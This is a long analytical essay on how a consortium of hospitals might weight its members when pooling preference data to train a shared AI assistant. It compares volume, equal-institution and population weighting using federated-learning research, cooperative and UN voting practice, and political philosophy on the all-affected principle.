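In the five-hospital case, s2 is about 0.05, roughly the variance of the five preferred settings. With m at 0.25, the expected squared errors are:

| Hospital | Own model | Pooled, volume weights | Pooled, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
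| B | 0.00006 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.00013 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| D and E | 0.00025 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| Average of the five | 0.00014 | 0.051 | 0.040 |

These figures are averages over all the values the hospitals might hold. As Donahue and Kleinberg point out, a hospital with unusual values will do worse than its average. Still, volume weights raise the average error by about a quarter compared with equal weights and help only Hospital A, even though they were supposed to be the accurate choice.

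### The best weights for a shared model

Donahue and Kleinberg work out the best weights for a model built to suit one contributor. Finding the best weights for a model that everyone has to share takes a short extension that is not in their paper. It needs one more input, a number pᵢ for how much contributor i's error ought to count, with the pᵢ summing to one. The total to minimize is then

Σ wᵢ²(s2 + m/nᵢ) + s2(1 − 2Σ pᵢwᵢ)

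At the best weights, moving a little weight from one contributor to another can't reduce this total. The slope 2wᵢ(s2 + m/nᵢ) − 2·s2·pᵢ must therefore be the same for every contributor. Calling that common slope 2k gives

wᵢ = (k + s2·pᵢ) / (s2 + m/nᵢ)

with k set so that the weights sum to one.

If the hospitals don't disagree, s2 is zero and the weights become proportional to nᵢ, which is the statistician's answer. If every hospital has ample data, m/nᵢ vanishes and wᵢ equals pᵢ, so the number of records no longer affects the weights.

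The five hospitals are very close to the ample-data case. If their errors count equally, the best weights are 0.2005 for A and 0.1996 each for D and E, and all five weights are within half a percent of equal. Hospital A has 11,000 more records than D, but its weight is less than 0.001 higher.

Volume weights are also optimal in one other case, when pᵢ is itself nᵢ/N. The formula then returns exactly nᵢ/N, whatever the noise and the disagreement. This choice of pᵢ gives the usual training objective, though agnostic federated learning instead trains for the worst-served contributor. A developer using the usual objective can truthfully say that volume weights minimize the average error, but only because that average already counts A's error twelve times as much as D's. The precision argument can't justify this choice of pᵢ, because it takes pᵢ as given.

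### How much noise would it take?

The example may overstate the case for equal weights because the hospitals estimate a single number, while a reward model has a great many parameters. In Donahue and Kleinberg's version for linear regression, the noise term grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The disagreement term also grows if the hospitals disagree about many parameters, but they may disagree about only a few. The table shows the best weights when the noise rises, the disagreement stays at 0.05 and the hospitals' errors count equally.

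| m | m/s2, in records | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.201 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.561 | 0.215 | 0.111 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The ratio m/s2 is the number of records at which a contributor's sampling noise equals the disagreement. Volume weights are about right when every contributor has far fewer records than that. This may well be true for rare clinical questions on which each hospital has only a handful of judgements. On common questions, the noise would have to be thousands of times greater than in the simple case to justify giving A a weight even close to 60%.

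Real records also vary in how noisy they are. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted preference records by how strongly they favoured one answer. Label consistency was 0.956 among the 500 strongest and 0.164 among the 500 weakest. Training only on the records with wrong labels produced a reward model that did worse than random guessing.

Carelessness also makes records less informative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotators who judge some items carefully and flip a coin on the rest. Under that model, if half of Hospital A's 12,000 records are coin flips, the full set is about as informative on an evenly split question as 3,000 careful records, because precision falls with the square of the careful share. The coin flips also pull A's apparent preference from 0.8 to 0.65 unless the developers correct for them. If weight rises with the number of records, a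 hospital has a reason to ask its doctors for fast judgements instead of careful ones.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they combine clinical trials. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every trial measures the same true effect and weights each trial by its precision, which is the same as weighting by volume if patients' results are equally variable in every trial. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs between trials and gives each trial a weight proportional to 1/(s2 + m/nᵢ). These are the weights in the formula above when all the pᵢ are equal. When effects vary a lot between trials, a very large trial gets only slightly more weight than a medium-sized one.

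The comparison with meta-analysis is limited because a meta-analysis estimates an average effect. The result doesn't affect the trials, so a statistician doesn't have to decide how much each trial's error should matter.

To use such weights, a consortium would have to estimate s2 by taking the spread of the hospitals' averages and subtracting the part that sampling noise explains. It can't estimate s2 from the pooled reward model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagree about them as when they agree, even when the training data include every annotator's label. The developers therefore need to keep each hospital's records, or at least its results, separate.

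### The argument from contribution

Volume weights also have a moral defence that doesn't depend on precision. Hospital A did most of the work, and by supplying more records it benefited the others more. Those who benefit others more are owed more in return, so if they are owed weight in the pooled model, A should have more of it.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, examine when larger contributors are owed more. They describe two hospitals, one of which has less data. If it has less because it is poor, they think it reasonable to aim for similar errors at both hospitals, which they call egalitarian fairness. If the two have similar resources and one has put less effort into collecting data, they think it may be reasonable to reward the other. Under what they call proportional fairness, a hospital with twice the data would have half the error. They don't choose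 between these standards, and they note that no arrangement can meet both. The number of records a hospital has doesn't show which standard applies, because a hospital could have few records through lack of money or lack of effort.

They then ask how far federated averaging with volume weights satisfies each standard. For the egalitarian standard, if no contributor has more than c × m/s2 records, then no contributor's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. When c is 1, for instance, the worst ratio is 3. They prove that this bound can't be improved. It is informative when data are scarce but very loose for the five hospitals, where m/s2 is 5 records and A has 12,000. That makes c 2,400 and the bound 4,801, while the actual ratio between D's error and A's is about 6.

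They prove that if no contributor would do better alone, a smaller contributor's error is at most inversely proportional to its amount of data. For example, a hospital with a fifth as much data as another has at most five times the other's error. If the smaller hospital's error is higher than that, at least one member would gain by leaving.

But rewarding a hospital with accuracy means something different when the model is learning values. If the hospitals were pooling scans to train a tumour detector, an error would be a missed tumour, and a more accurate detector would be a fair reward for good data. When they pool judgements about firmness, a hospital's "error" is the distance between how the assistant behaves and how the hospital wants it to behave. In the formula above, D's error exceeds A's by 2 × s2 × (w_A − w_D), which depends only on disagreement and weights. Rewarding A with a lower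 error therefore requires moving the assistant towards A's values and away from someone else's.

The last step of the argument therefore fails. Twelve thousand careful judgements can entitle Hospital A to something in return, but the patients of Hospital C didn't create that obligation, and weighting by volume puts part of the burden on them. The consortium could compensate A in the other ways suggested earlier.

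A hospital's extra data does earn it influence on questions that no other hospital has judged. The model has no other judgements to learn from there, so it will use that hospital's values. This doesn't justify giving the hospital more weight on questions that others have also answered.

### The threat to leave

Hospital A could threaten to leave unless it gets more weight, without arguing that it deserves more, and a consortium might give in for practical reasons.

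Donahue and Kleinberg's 2020 paper analyses this decision. If all contributors have the same number of records and use volume weights, each does best in the full group when that number is below m/s2, and alone when it is above. When contributors differ in size, the group can split. In one of the paper's examples, m is 10 and s2 is 1, so the threshold is 10 records. Two contributors have 5 records each and a third has 25. If all three join together, the small ones each have an error of 1.55 and the large one has an error of 0.41. If the large one leaves and the small ones stay together, its error falls to 0.40 and theirs to 1.50. This split is the only stable arrangement.

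An example in the 2023 paper pairs a contributor that has 6 records with a larger one. The larger one gains from pooling if it has 20 records. If it has 40, both should leave the pair because each would have a lower error alone. The larger one's error would fall from 0.251 to 0.250, and the smaller one's from 1.73 to 1.67.

By this measure all five hospitals should leave, because the threshold is 5 records and the smallest hospital has 1,000. Even with 60% of the weight, A's expected error is about 500 times what it would be with its own model. Extra weight therefore can't keep A in the consortium unless A gets nearly all the weight. If A stays, it is for reasons the formula leaves out, such as sharing the cost of development or giving doctors who move between hospitals the same assistant.

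The other four institutions wouldn't lose much precision if A left. With equal weights, the standard error of the average would rise from 0.0053 to 0.0066. They might lose more in other ways, since A's records could cover rare conditions or make a larger project possible. A's bargaining power depends on such factors, which are only loosely related to its record count.

Letting each hospital adapt the model addresses the threat better than extra weight does. Donahue and Kleinberg show that when every contributor can choose its own weights for combining everyone's results, none does better in a smaller group. For the five hospitals this is hardly pooling, because on the single question of firmness A would put 99.97% of the weight on its own records and D 99.6%, but hospitals can share what they agree on and adapt the rest.

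Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that a reward model has to learn to detect what distinguishes two answers, which is the same for everyone, and also which side of that difference a given contributor prefers. They simulated 40 contributors with equal amounts of data, divided into four groups by whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. The contributors trained a reward model by federated averaging, and each then fine-tuned it on its own records.

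When the two groups that liked elementary answers had 15 members each and the other two had 5 each, the shared model after 200 rounds agreed with one large group about 98% of the time and with one small group about 10%. After ten steps of fine-tuning, average accuracy was about 62%. When the server instead sampled every group in every round, average accuracy was 55% before fine-tuning but 92% after ten steps. The conflicting preferences had largely cancelled out, but the model had kept the shared ability to tell the answers apart.

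The imbalance mostly slowed learning rather than preventing it. After 400 rounds, ordinary federated averaging also reached about 91% with ten steps of fine-tuning. On real annotators' judgements of summaries, the balanced method led only slightly, 64.4% to 63.0%. Even so, the experiment suggests how a consortium could use all of A's records without letting A decide which way the assistant leans. The final version of the method weights contributors by data volume within each group, whose members want the same thing, but gives every group equal weight.

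### Counting copies

Record counts are also easy to inflate. Suppose Hospital D submits each of its 1,000 records twelve times, without any new judgements from doctors. It now has as many records as Hospital A, and each hospital has 39% of the weight. The weighted average falls from 0.655 to 0.53 and the weighted median from 0.8 to 0.6.

Developers who hold the data can look for duplicates. In federated training they can't, and Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that contributors declare the size of their own datasets and the server doesn't check. *Federated Learning* (2021) describes the wider problem that a faulty contributor can corrupt both its update and how the server processes it.

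A hospital can inflate its record count without meaning to cheat. It might log every click as a preference, or have an AI model label comparisons that its doctors never read. Driss and colleagues trained one reward model on 45,000 human judgements and another on the same judgements plus 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With every record weighted equally, the second model did no better than the first. They also found that adding records from suspected bots could make a reward model worse.

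Labels produced by a model weaken both arguments for weighting by data volume. The extra records add less information than you would expect from their number, and labelling them took no doctor's time. The labels may also reflect the values of whoever built the labelling model, and those values would then enter the consortium under the hospital's name.

### Measuring contribution instead

If the number of records is a poor measure of contribution, developers could try to measure contribution directly. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called FedCE. In every round, FedCE measures how much the direction of each hospital's update differs from that of the others' combined update, and how badly a model without that hospital's parameters performs on the hospital's own data. It multiplies or adds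 the two results, accumulates them over the rounds and uses them as weights. A hospital therefore gets more weight for supplying something the others lack, but not for adding records that repeat what it has already supplied.

The tests covered two tasks, outlining structures in retinal photographs from six sources and in prostate scans from six institutions. The score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the true one, with 100 as a perfect match.

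| | Retina: average | Retina: worst source | Prostate: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source alone | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| Volume weights | 78.3 | 40.8 | 87.8 |
| FedCE (multiplied) | 83.1 | 57.3 | 88.3 |

The FedCE study measured each source's contribution by removing it and recording how much performance fell. The correlation between these losses and the volume weights was −0.40 for the retinal images and 0.03 for the prostate scans. With only six sources, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The correlations with FedCE's own weights were 0.95 and 0.93. Neither dataset therefore supports the first step of the argument from contribution, that more records mean more benefit to the others.

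The retinal results also show, in real data, that sources can have an incentive to leave the pool. All six did better alone than in the pool with volume weights. With FedCE, three of them did better in the pool than alone, but the source with the most unusual images still scored 22 points lower than it did alone.

It isn't clear that FedCE's reasoning applies to values, despite its obvious appeal for a consortium. An unusual retinal image helps because it has a correct outline that the model wouldn't otherwise learn, whereas an unusual preference has no correct answer to learn. Suppose the hospitals were weighted by how far each one's preferred firmness is from the average of the other four. Hospital A would get a weight of 0.35 and C 0.27, while E, the most moderate, would get 0.06. A hospital that exaggerated its preference would then raise its own weight as well as put a more extreme value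 into the average. If A reported 1 instead of 0.8, its weight would rise to 0.42, and the weighted average would go from 0.50 to 0.60. With fixed equal weights, the same exaggeration would move the average by only 0.04.

Xu, Cao and colleagues (2023) treat unusual contributors in the opposite way. In *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation*, they also reject weighting by sample share, which they call naive and potentially unfair. But they give less weight to a contributor whose data differ greatly from the rest, since a model's performance on such data is harder to guarantee. Both papers present their weights as fairer and report better results than volume weights. Whether a dissenting hospital is a valuable source or a noisy one is a question about values, which a consortium cannot answer by using either method.

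Driss and colleagues choose a small, trusted target dataset and learn the record weights that make the reward model perform best on it, so they don't have to define a good contributor. With a target of science, mathematics and coding questions, this reduced the error measure on new questions from 0.663 to 0.557. The learned weights also made the AI labels useful, so combining them with human judgements worked better than using either source alone.

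This is a good way to deal with bots, duplicates and careless records. But the target dataset now sets the weights, as the pᵢ did in the earlier formula. If Hospital A's senior doctors wrote it, the method would give more weight to records that agree with them. A consortium could use the method safely for questions with an agreed answer. For other questions, it would first have to decide whose judgements belong in the target, and in what proportions.

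### Who gains from volume weights

Volume weighting favours institutions that produce many usable records. To produce them, a hospital needs doctors with time to make judgements, digital systems that capture those judgements and money to prepare the data. Donahue and Kleinberg note that a low-resource hospital may have less data because of past discrimination and unequal access to technology. Under volume weighting, a hospital disadvantaged in these ways also gets less say over how the assistant behaves.

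Busy institutions also gain influence. If the assistant collects preference records as doctors use it, the hospitals that use it most will supply the most records. Doctors are likely to use an assistant more when it suits them, so an early advantage could grow. As the assistant moved towards A's preferences, A's doctors would use it more, and their records would move it further.

In the five-hospital case, Hospital A supplies 24 records for every 1,000 people it serves, and Hospital C supplies about 1.5. Under volume weights, each person A serves therefore counts about 16 times as much as each person C serves.

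## One vote per institution

Equal institutional weighting gives each of K contributors a weight of 1/K, regardless of its size or how much data it supplies, so the five hospitals get 0.2 each.

One vote per institution removes Hospital A's advantage but does not treat people equally. Hospital E has a weight of 1.11 per million people served, and Hospital C has 0.15, so one person served by E carries about seven times the weight of one served by C. This gap is smaller than the largest one under volume weights, which was about 16 to 1, but it favours a different hospital.

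Defenders of equal votes have to explain why each institution, rather than each person, should get one vote. They can argue that independent parties have equal standing, that small parties need protection from large ones, or that no better measure exists.

### Equal standing

The Charter of the United Nations bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" and gives each country one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of size or wealth. However, a country that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote.

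Members have equal votes in the Assembly, but its powers are limited. It divides the organisation's costs among the members, but otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, and its own members have unequal power. Each of the 15 has one vote, but any of the five permanent members can block a decision on anything except procedure. Equal votes are easier to accept when the losing side can mostly ignore the result. That is harder with a pooled model, because every hospital that uses it gets the same assistant.

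Cooperatives, which are businesses owned by their members, have a similar rule. According to *The Rochdale Principles and Practices*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the Rochdale Pioneers gave each member of their consumer cooperative one vote, however much the member had invested, because they held that the person mattered rather than the person's wealth.

The International Cooperative Alliance (ICA), the cooperative movement's world body, adopted the current wording of its principles in 1995. In ICA's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, the rule of one member, one vote covers only "primary" cooperatives, whose members are usually people. Cooperatives at other levels need only be "organised in a democratic manner". A consortium of hospitals is more like a cooperative of cooperatives, and many of those use proportional voting, partly to reflect how many members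 each cooperative has, according to ICA's *Guidance Notes to the Co-operative Principles*.

The ICA follows this practice itself. Its members are national federations and other organisations, whose votes depend on how many individual cooperative members they represent. In the papers for its General Assembly of 15 September, the ICA (2026) rejects one vote per organisation as unfair to countries where a single organisation represents the whole movement. The Rochdale argument that people count equally is a reason not to give equal votes to organisations of very different sizes.

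Cooperatives can also weight votes unequally when they have different kinds of members. ICA's *Full List of the Matters highlighted ‘for future consideration’* (2026) accepts that consumers, employees and other categories may need different voting weights. The Guidance Notes describe a hospital in Barcelona whose advisory board has 12 members for 166,000 users and 3 for 800 workers, which gives each worker about 50 times as much representation as each user.

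### Do institutions count in their own right?

The argument from equal standing works only if an institution matters for some reason other than the number of people in it. Philosophers have debated this most fully for states.

Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, defends states as the places where political communities determine their own way of life. His argument also starts from individuals, because a state's standing rests on its people's right "to live as members of a historic community". He thinks outsiders know too little about a country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it, so they should presume a "fit" between the two, even if the government is undemocratic. The presumption fails in extreme cases, such as massacre, enslavement or a subject nation's revolt.

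Walzer imagines that Algeria has a repressive religious regime with deep roots in the country's culture, and that Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into social democrats with no sense of loss. He asks readers to assume that Swedish social democracy is far better, but he is still certain that Sweden should not use the chemical. A small institution might fear something similar from a pooled model, which could gradually replace the institution's way of doing things with someone else's.

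Walzer was answering four critics, Charles Beitz, David Luban, Gerald Doppelt and Richard Wasserstrom, who objected that his theory puts the rights of states above those of individuals. Luban argued that people have basic rights to security and subsistence, which outsiders may defend even against the people's own government. Beitz argued that countries had become too interdependent to treat as separate political arenas. Walzer replied that they were still separate enough, citing the importance that former colonies attach to their independence. He added that rights can be enforced only within communities that have collectively recognised them, and that no such community yet covers the whole world. In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), Beitz identified collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's position.

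Even if Walzer is right, it doesn't follow that institutions should have equal votes. Self-determination is a claim against interference, but a vote on a pooled model gives an institution some control over other people, since any change E's weight makes to the assistant also affects C's 1.3 million people. Walzer's argument better supports E's right to stay out, or to adapt the assistant for its own use.

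The argument is also weaker for hospitals than for countries. A hospital's patients rarely share a history or political life that the hospital expresses, and the preferred settings in the five-hospital case come from doctors. The consortium can ask patients whether their hospital's position suits them instead of presuming that it does.

The individualist view also has a gap, because population weights depend on how many people a hospital serves, not on what those people want. C's doctors get 0.433 of the weight whether or not C's patients agree with them. If those patients were evenly divided between two positions, counting each person equally would mean splitting C's weight between those positions. Without evidence of what patients want, population weighting may benefit the people who run large institutions more than the people those institutions serve.

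### Protecting small members

Equal weights give every hospital the same voting power, 0.375, while population weights leave Hospital E with none. Equal weighting fits the ICA's advice that larger cooperatives should not let their size and influence dominate joint organisations.

But equal votes also let small hospitals overrule large ones. A, D and E together serve 1 million people but can outvote B and C, which serve 2 million. Equal votes don't protect a small hospital with unusual values either, since the other four can outvote it every time.

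A higher threshold reduces the first problem. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly on important questions. The same rule would require four votes out of five in the hospital consortium. Any winning group would then serve at least 1.7 million of the 3 million people. Each hospital's voting power would fall to 0.25, because its vote would matter only when exactly three of the other four were in favour.

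The ICA guidance for cooperatives of cooperatives has the more modest aim of ensuring that the smallest members do not have so little influence that they feel disenfranchised. A minimum weight could achieve this, so protection is a good reason to give E some real influence, but not necessarily as much as C has.

### Not knowing a better measure

A precise argument supports equal weights when the developers know nothing that distinguishes one hospital from another. It also assumes that their expected loss is convex, as it is with squared error, which means that averaging several sets of weights never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses.

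Shuffling an unequal set of weights among the hospitals doesn't change the expected loss, since the developers can't tell the hospitals apart. Averaging over all the shuffles gives each hospital a weight of 1/K. By convexity, the expected loss with these equal weights is no greater than with the original ones, so no other set of weights does better.

The consortium, however, knows how many people each hospital serves and how accurate each one is on cases with an agreed answer. The members may disagree about which of these facts should count, but that uncertainty is no reason to spread weight evenly over hospitals rather than over something else. An even spread over hospitals gives each of them 0.2, while an even spread over people gives C 0.433. Someone unsure which of the four schemes in the first section to use could average them, which would give A 0.33.

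Simplicity is a better reason for equal votes. Equal weights require no measurements, so members have no figures to dispute or inflate. When the ICA consulted its members about its size-based voting system, the most common complaint, made in 19 of 40 responses, was that it was hard to understand. But 13 responses complained that voting power didn't reflect the size of the movement represented, and equal votes would widen that gap.

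### Splitting and merging

Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one institution. Suppose Hospital A registers its five campuses as separate members, while the patients, doctors and opinions at every hospital stay the same. The consortium now has nine members, and A's share rises from 1/5 to 5/9. The average setting goes from 0.46 to 0.61, the median goes from 0.4 to 0.8, and A wins every majority vote.

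Merging has the opposite effect. If C and D merge, their combined share falls from 2/5 to 1/4. If the merged hospital prefers 0.25, halfway between their old settings, the average rises from 0.46 to 0.51, although both wanted it lower. The vote on the principle that the assistant should lean towards recommending one treatment changes from a three-to-two defeat to a tie.

If one of K institutions splits into k parts, its combined share of the vote rises from 1/K to k/(K + k − 1), which approaches one as k grows. A rule prevents this only if the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole. Population weights meet this condition, because A's five campuses together serve the same 500,000 people. Volume weights meet it too, though a hospital can still inflate its records.

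A consortium could apply an ownership test and count all hospitals with the same owner as one member. A could get around this by turning its campuses into legally separate charities that still follow its policies. The test can also be too strict. A national health service may own dozens of hospitals whose doctors disagree about a great deal, yet those hospitals would share one vote. The ICA has a related problem when its members overlap, because the same cooperators could be counted twice. Its method for subtracting duplicates is difficult to administer and draws complaints.

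Another remedy is to cap the total weight of members with the same parent body. If A's group were capped at 1/5, each campus would have 1/25, and A would gain nothing by registering them separately. But the consortium would still have to decide which members belong together, and members under the same cap would compete for weight. The ICA limits each country's total votes, and in 11 countries existing members lose votes whenever a new one joins. The ICA cites this as an obstacle to recruiting members.

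The proposal prepared for the ICA's September assembly would remove the country caps and the subtraction for double-counting. Half of the voting formula would depend on fees and half on the number of memberships represented. In a simulation, Japan's share of the votes rose to 10%, whereas no country currently has more than 3%. The membership half of the formula would also reward organisations for splitting up. An organisation with 5 million memberships would get 7 votes for them, while ten organisations with 500,000 each would get 5 each, or 50 in total. Each would have to pay its own fee, which might discourage some from splitting.

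### Counting distinct values

A consortium could ignore legal structure and give one vote to each distinct set of values. A's five campuses would then share one vote if they all held the same values.

Developers face a similar problem with answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-duplicate answers to the training data can substantially change the scores that standard reward learning produces. In the earlier example with three replies, the cautious reply overtakes the middle one once firm replies make up less than about 15% of the answers compared. If the hospitals split evenly between any two copies, adding four near-copies of the cautious reply would be enough, because only one answer in seven would then be firm.

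Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. Halpern and colleagues explain that each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate answer. On the firmness scale, replies at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would have weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Near-copies of the cautious reply would share its 0.35. This keeps the scores stable when preferences change gradually from one answer to the next, but someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between answers.

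That choice is harder to defend when the weights belong to institutions. Suppose the consortium treats hospitals as one profile if their settings differ by at most 0.1. C and D qualify, as do D and E, but C and E differ by 0.2. Grouping C with D gives an average of 0.51, grouping D with E gives 0.49, and grouping all three gives 0.57. With all three grouped, the principle about recommending one treatment passes by two profiles to one, although the hospitals against it serve 60% of the people.

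Counting profiles also penalises agreement. If C, D and E reached similar views independently, that is hardly a reason to take votes away from them. Two hospitals with the same values still serve different people, even though a second copy of an answer adds little information. A's campuses could also report slightly different settings and be counted as separate profiles.

### When equal votes are right

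Equal votes make sense when the members are about the same size. The gap in weight per person equals the ratio of their sizes, so if the largest hospital served 1.5 times as many people as the smallest, a person at the smallest would count 1.5 times as much. Many consortia would accept that difference to avoid arguing over population figures. Even among countries of unequal size, equal votes can produce the greatest total welfare.

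Equal votes are also reasonable when each institution represents a distinct moral tradition. Suppose a Catholic, a Jewish, a Muslim and a secular hospital are deciding how an assistant should discuss withdrawing life support. The number of patients at a hospital is not evidence that its tradition is right, and weighting by size could let the largest hospital decide for all four. But each hospital would have to represent its tradition credibly, and no two could represent the same one. If a second Catholic hospital joined with its own vote, the Catholic position would count twice. Separate versions of the assistant might still suit the hospitals better than a compromise.

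Some questions are about the agreement between the institutions, such as how a member can leave or who may inspect its records. Every hospital takes on the same legal obligations, whatever its size, so equal votes are a natural choice for these questions, even if the consortium weights hospitals differently when setting the assistant's values.

For those values, equal votes favour small institutions and whoever decides what counts as an institution. The UN General Assembly can admit a new country, with an equal vote, only if the Security Council recommends it, and any permanent member of the Council can block that recommendation. In the hospital consortium, whoever decides membership can count A's campuses as five members and move the average setting to 0.61, most of the way back to the 0.655 that volume weights gave.

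## Weighting by affected population: who counts and for how much

Population weighting counts each person served equally, wherever they are treated, so Hospital C gets the most weight and Hospital E the least. But the moral argument for counting equally is about people, and a consortium has to adapt that argument before using it to weight hospitals.

### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects that person's interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend participation across borders. A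 friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin accepted that, under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting the boundaries of groups that decide together.

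Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to preserve that purpose by counting only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The same limit would suit a consortium. It would include patients whose doctors will use the assistant and exclude people who might have been affected by a different product that the hospitals could never have built.

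The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom a rule legally binds. In a hospital, that might include the doctors who have to use the assistant but not the patients who live with the results. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, so that being bound by a rule is one way of being affected.

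### Power in proportion to stakes

The all-affected principle gives the patients of all five hospitals a say, but doesn't settle how much. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much their interests depend on which option is chosen, where interests mean human flourishing and not just money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not create a stake. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections.

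Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend weighting votes by stakes partly by appeal to equal respect. The usual argument for one person, one vote makes the same appeal, but it assumes that everyone has similar stakes. When stakes differ greatly, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are the disrespectful arrangement, because people with almost nothing to lose can overrule people with a great deal to lose.

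They also appeal to autonomy, since people have more control over their lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give an example in which three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two. Each person supports the proposal that matters to them and opposes the others. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, so everyone loses the vote they care about most. If each person has 60% of the weight on their own proposal, all three pass.

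The autonomy argument is awkward for a consortium because it implies that if the assistant's firmness at Hospital C affected only C's patients, C alone should control it. The hospitals need pooled weights only because they have committed to a single setting. Anyone who defends population weights on grounds of autonomy should therefore want each hospital to adapt the assistant where possible.

### The theorem

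Brighouse and Fleurbaey's remaining argument is that proportional weights produce good outcomes. They measure outcomes by a prioritarian standard, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. To express this, they put each person's level of interests I through a function f that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and add up the results. For a choice between options x and y, person i's vote has the weight

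|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher prioritarian total.

Suppose an assistant's manner affects three patients, whose interests run from 0 to 100, and f is the square root.

| Patient | Interests if the assistant is firm | Interests if it is cautious | Square roots | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
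| 1 | 64 | 49 | 8 and 7 | Firm | 1 |
| 2 | 81 | 64 | 9 and 8 | Firm | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 1 and 4 | Cautious | 3 |

The firm assistant wins by two to one with one vote each, but the cautious one wins by three to two with the theorem's weights. The square roots add up to 18 for firm and 19 for cautious, so the weighted vote has picked the better option by the prioritarian standard. It always will, because its margin is the difference between the two totals. For the same reason, it cannot produce the cycles possible under ordinary majority voting, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

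The outcome depends heavily on f. A cautious assistant gains Patient 3 15 points and loses Patient 1 the same number, but Patient 3 gets three times the weight because they start so low. If every point counted the same, the weights would be 15, 17 and 15, and the firm assistant would win by 32 to 15. The theorem holds for any amount of priority to the worse off, including none, so the consortium would have to get f from somewhere else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take it from a theory of social justice.

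They argue that voting is still useful when the stakes are known this precisely, because you can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a hospital may know that the assistant's manner matters a lot to patients with advanced cancer, but not which manner they would want.

The theorem concerns voting weights, not voting power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reasonably say the difference hardly matters in large electorates, but a consortium of five is small. In a majority vote with population weights, Hospital E has no voting power, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey think everyone with a stake should have some.

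### Can anyone measure a stake?

Angell and Huseby explain that weighting votes by stakes requires knowing how many of each person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are and how much the decision affects them. Nobody is going to collect this information for 3 million people, and Angell and Huseby grant that trying to might invade people's privacy. Hospitals would also have a reason to exaggerate their patients' stakes, because doing so would increase the hospitals' own weight.

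A defender can reply that the principle is an ideal for judging institutions, not a procedure for running them. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, compares it to utilitarianism, which can be correct as a standard even if nobody can calculate total well-being before every decision. This reply protects the principle, but the consortium still has only a rough substitute for stakes, which members can dispute. Using figures that outsiders can check, such as the number of patients with serious diagnoses, would help.

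Weighting by affected interests could also favor the rich, because people with more property have more interests that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake need not mean having a strong interest, and that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a small, poor community's way of life depends. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. In the hospital case, the institution's stake should be kept separate from its patients' stakes. Hospital A might earn more if the assistant pressed people to have surgery, but that is no reason to give its patients more weight.

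Strong opinions about other people's lives don't count either. Arrhenius gives the example of someone so disgusted by a neighbour's reading or sex life that their own well-being suffers, and thinks this person should still have no power over the neighbour. Similarly, the doctors at A may be appalled that C's patients get a list of options with no recommendation, but that doesn't give the doctors a stake in how those patients are treated.

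### Stakes depend on the options

David Miller argued that the all-affected principle is circular. Suppose the choice is between two policies, one that would harm a group and one that would leave it as it was. We seem to need to know which policy will win before we can tell whether the group is affected, and so whether it should take part in the decision.

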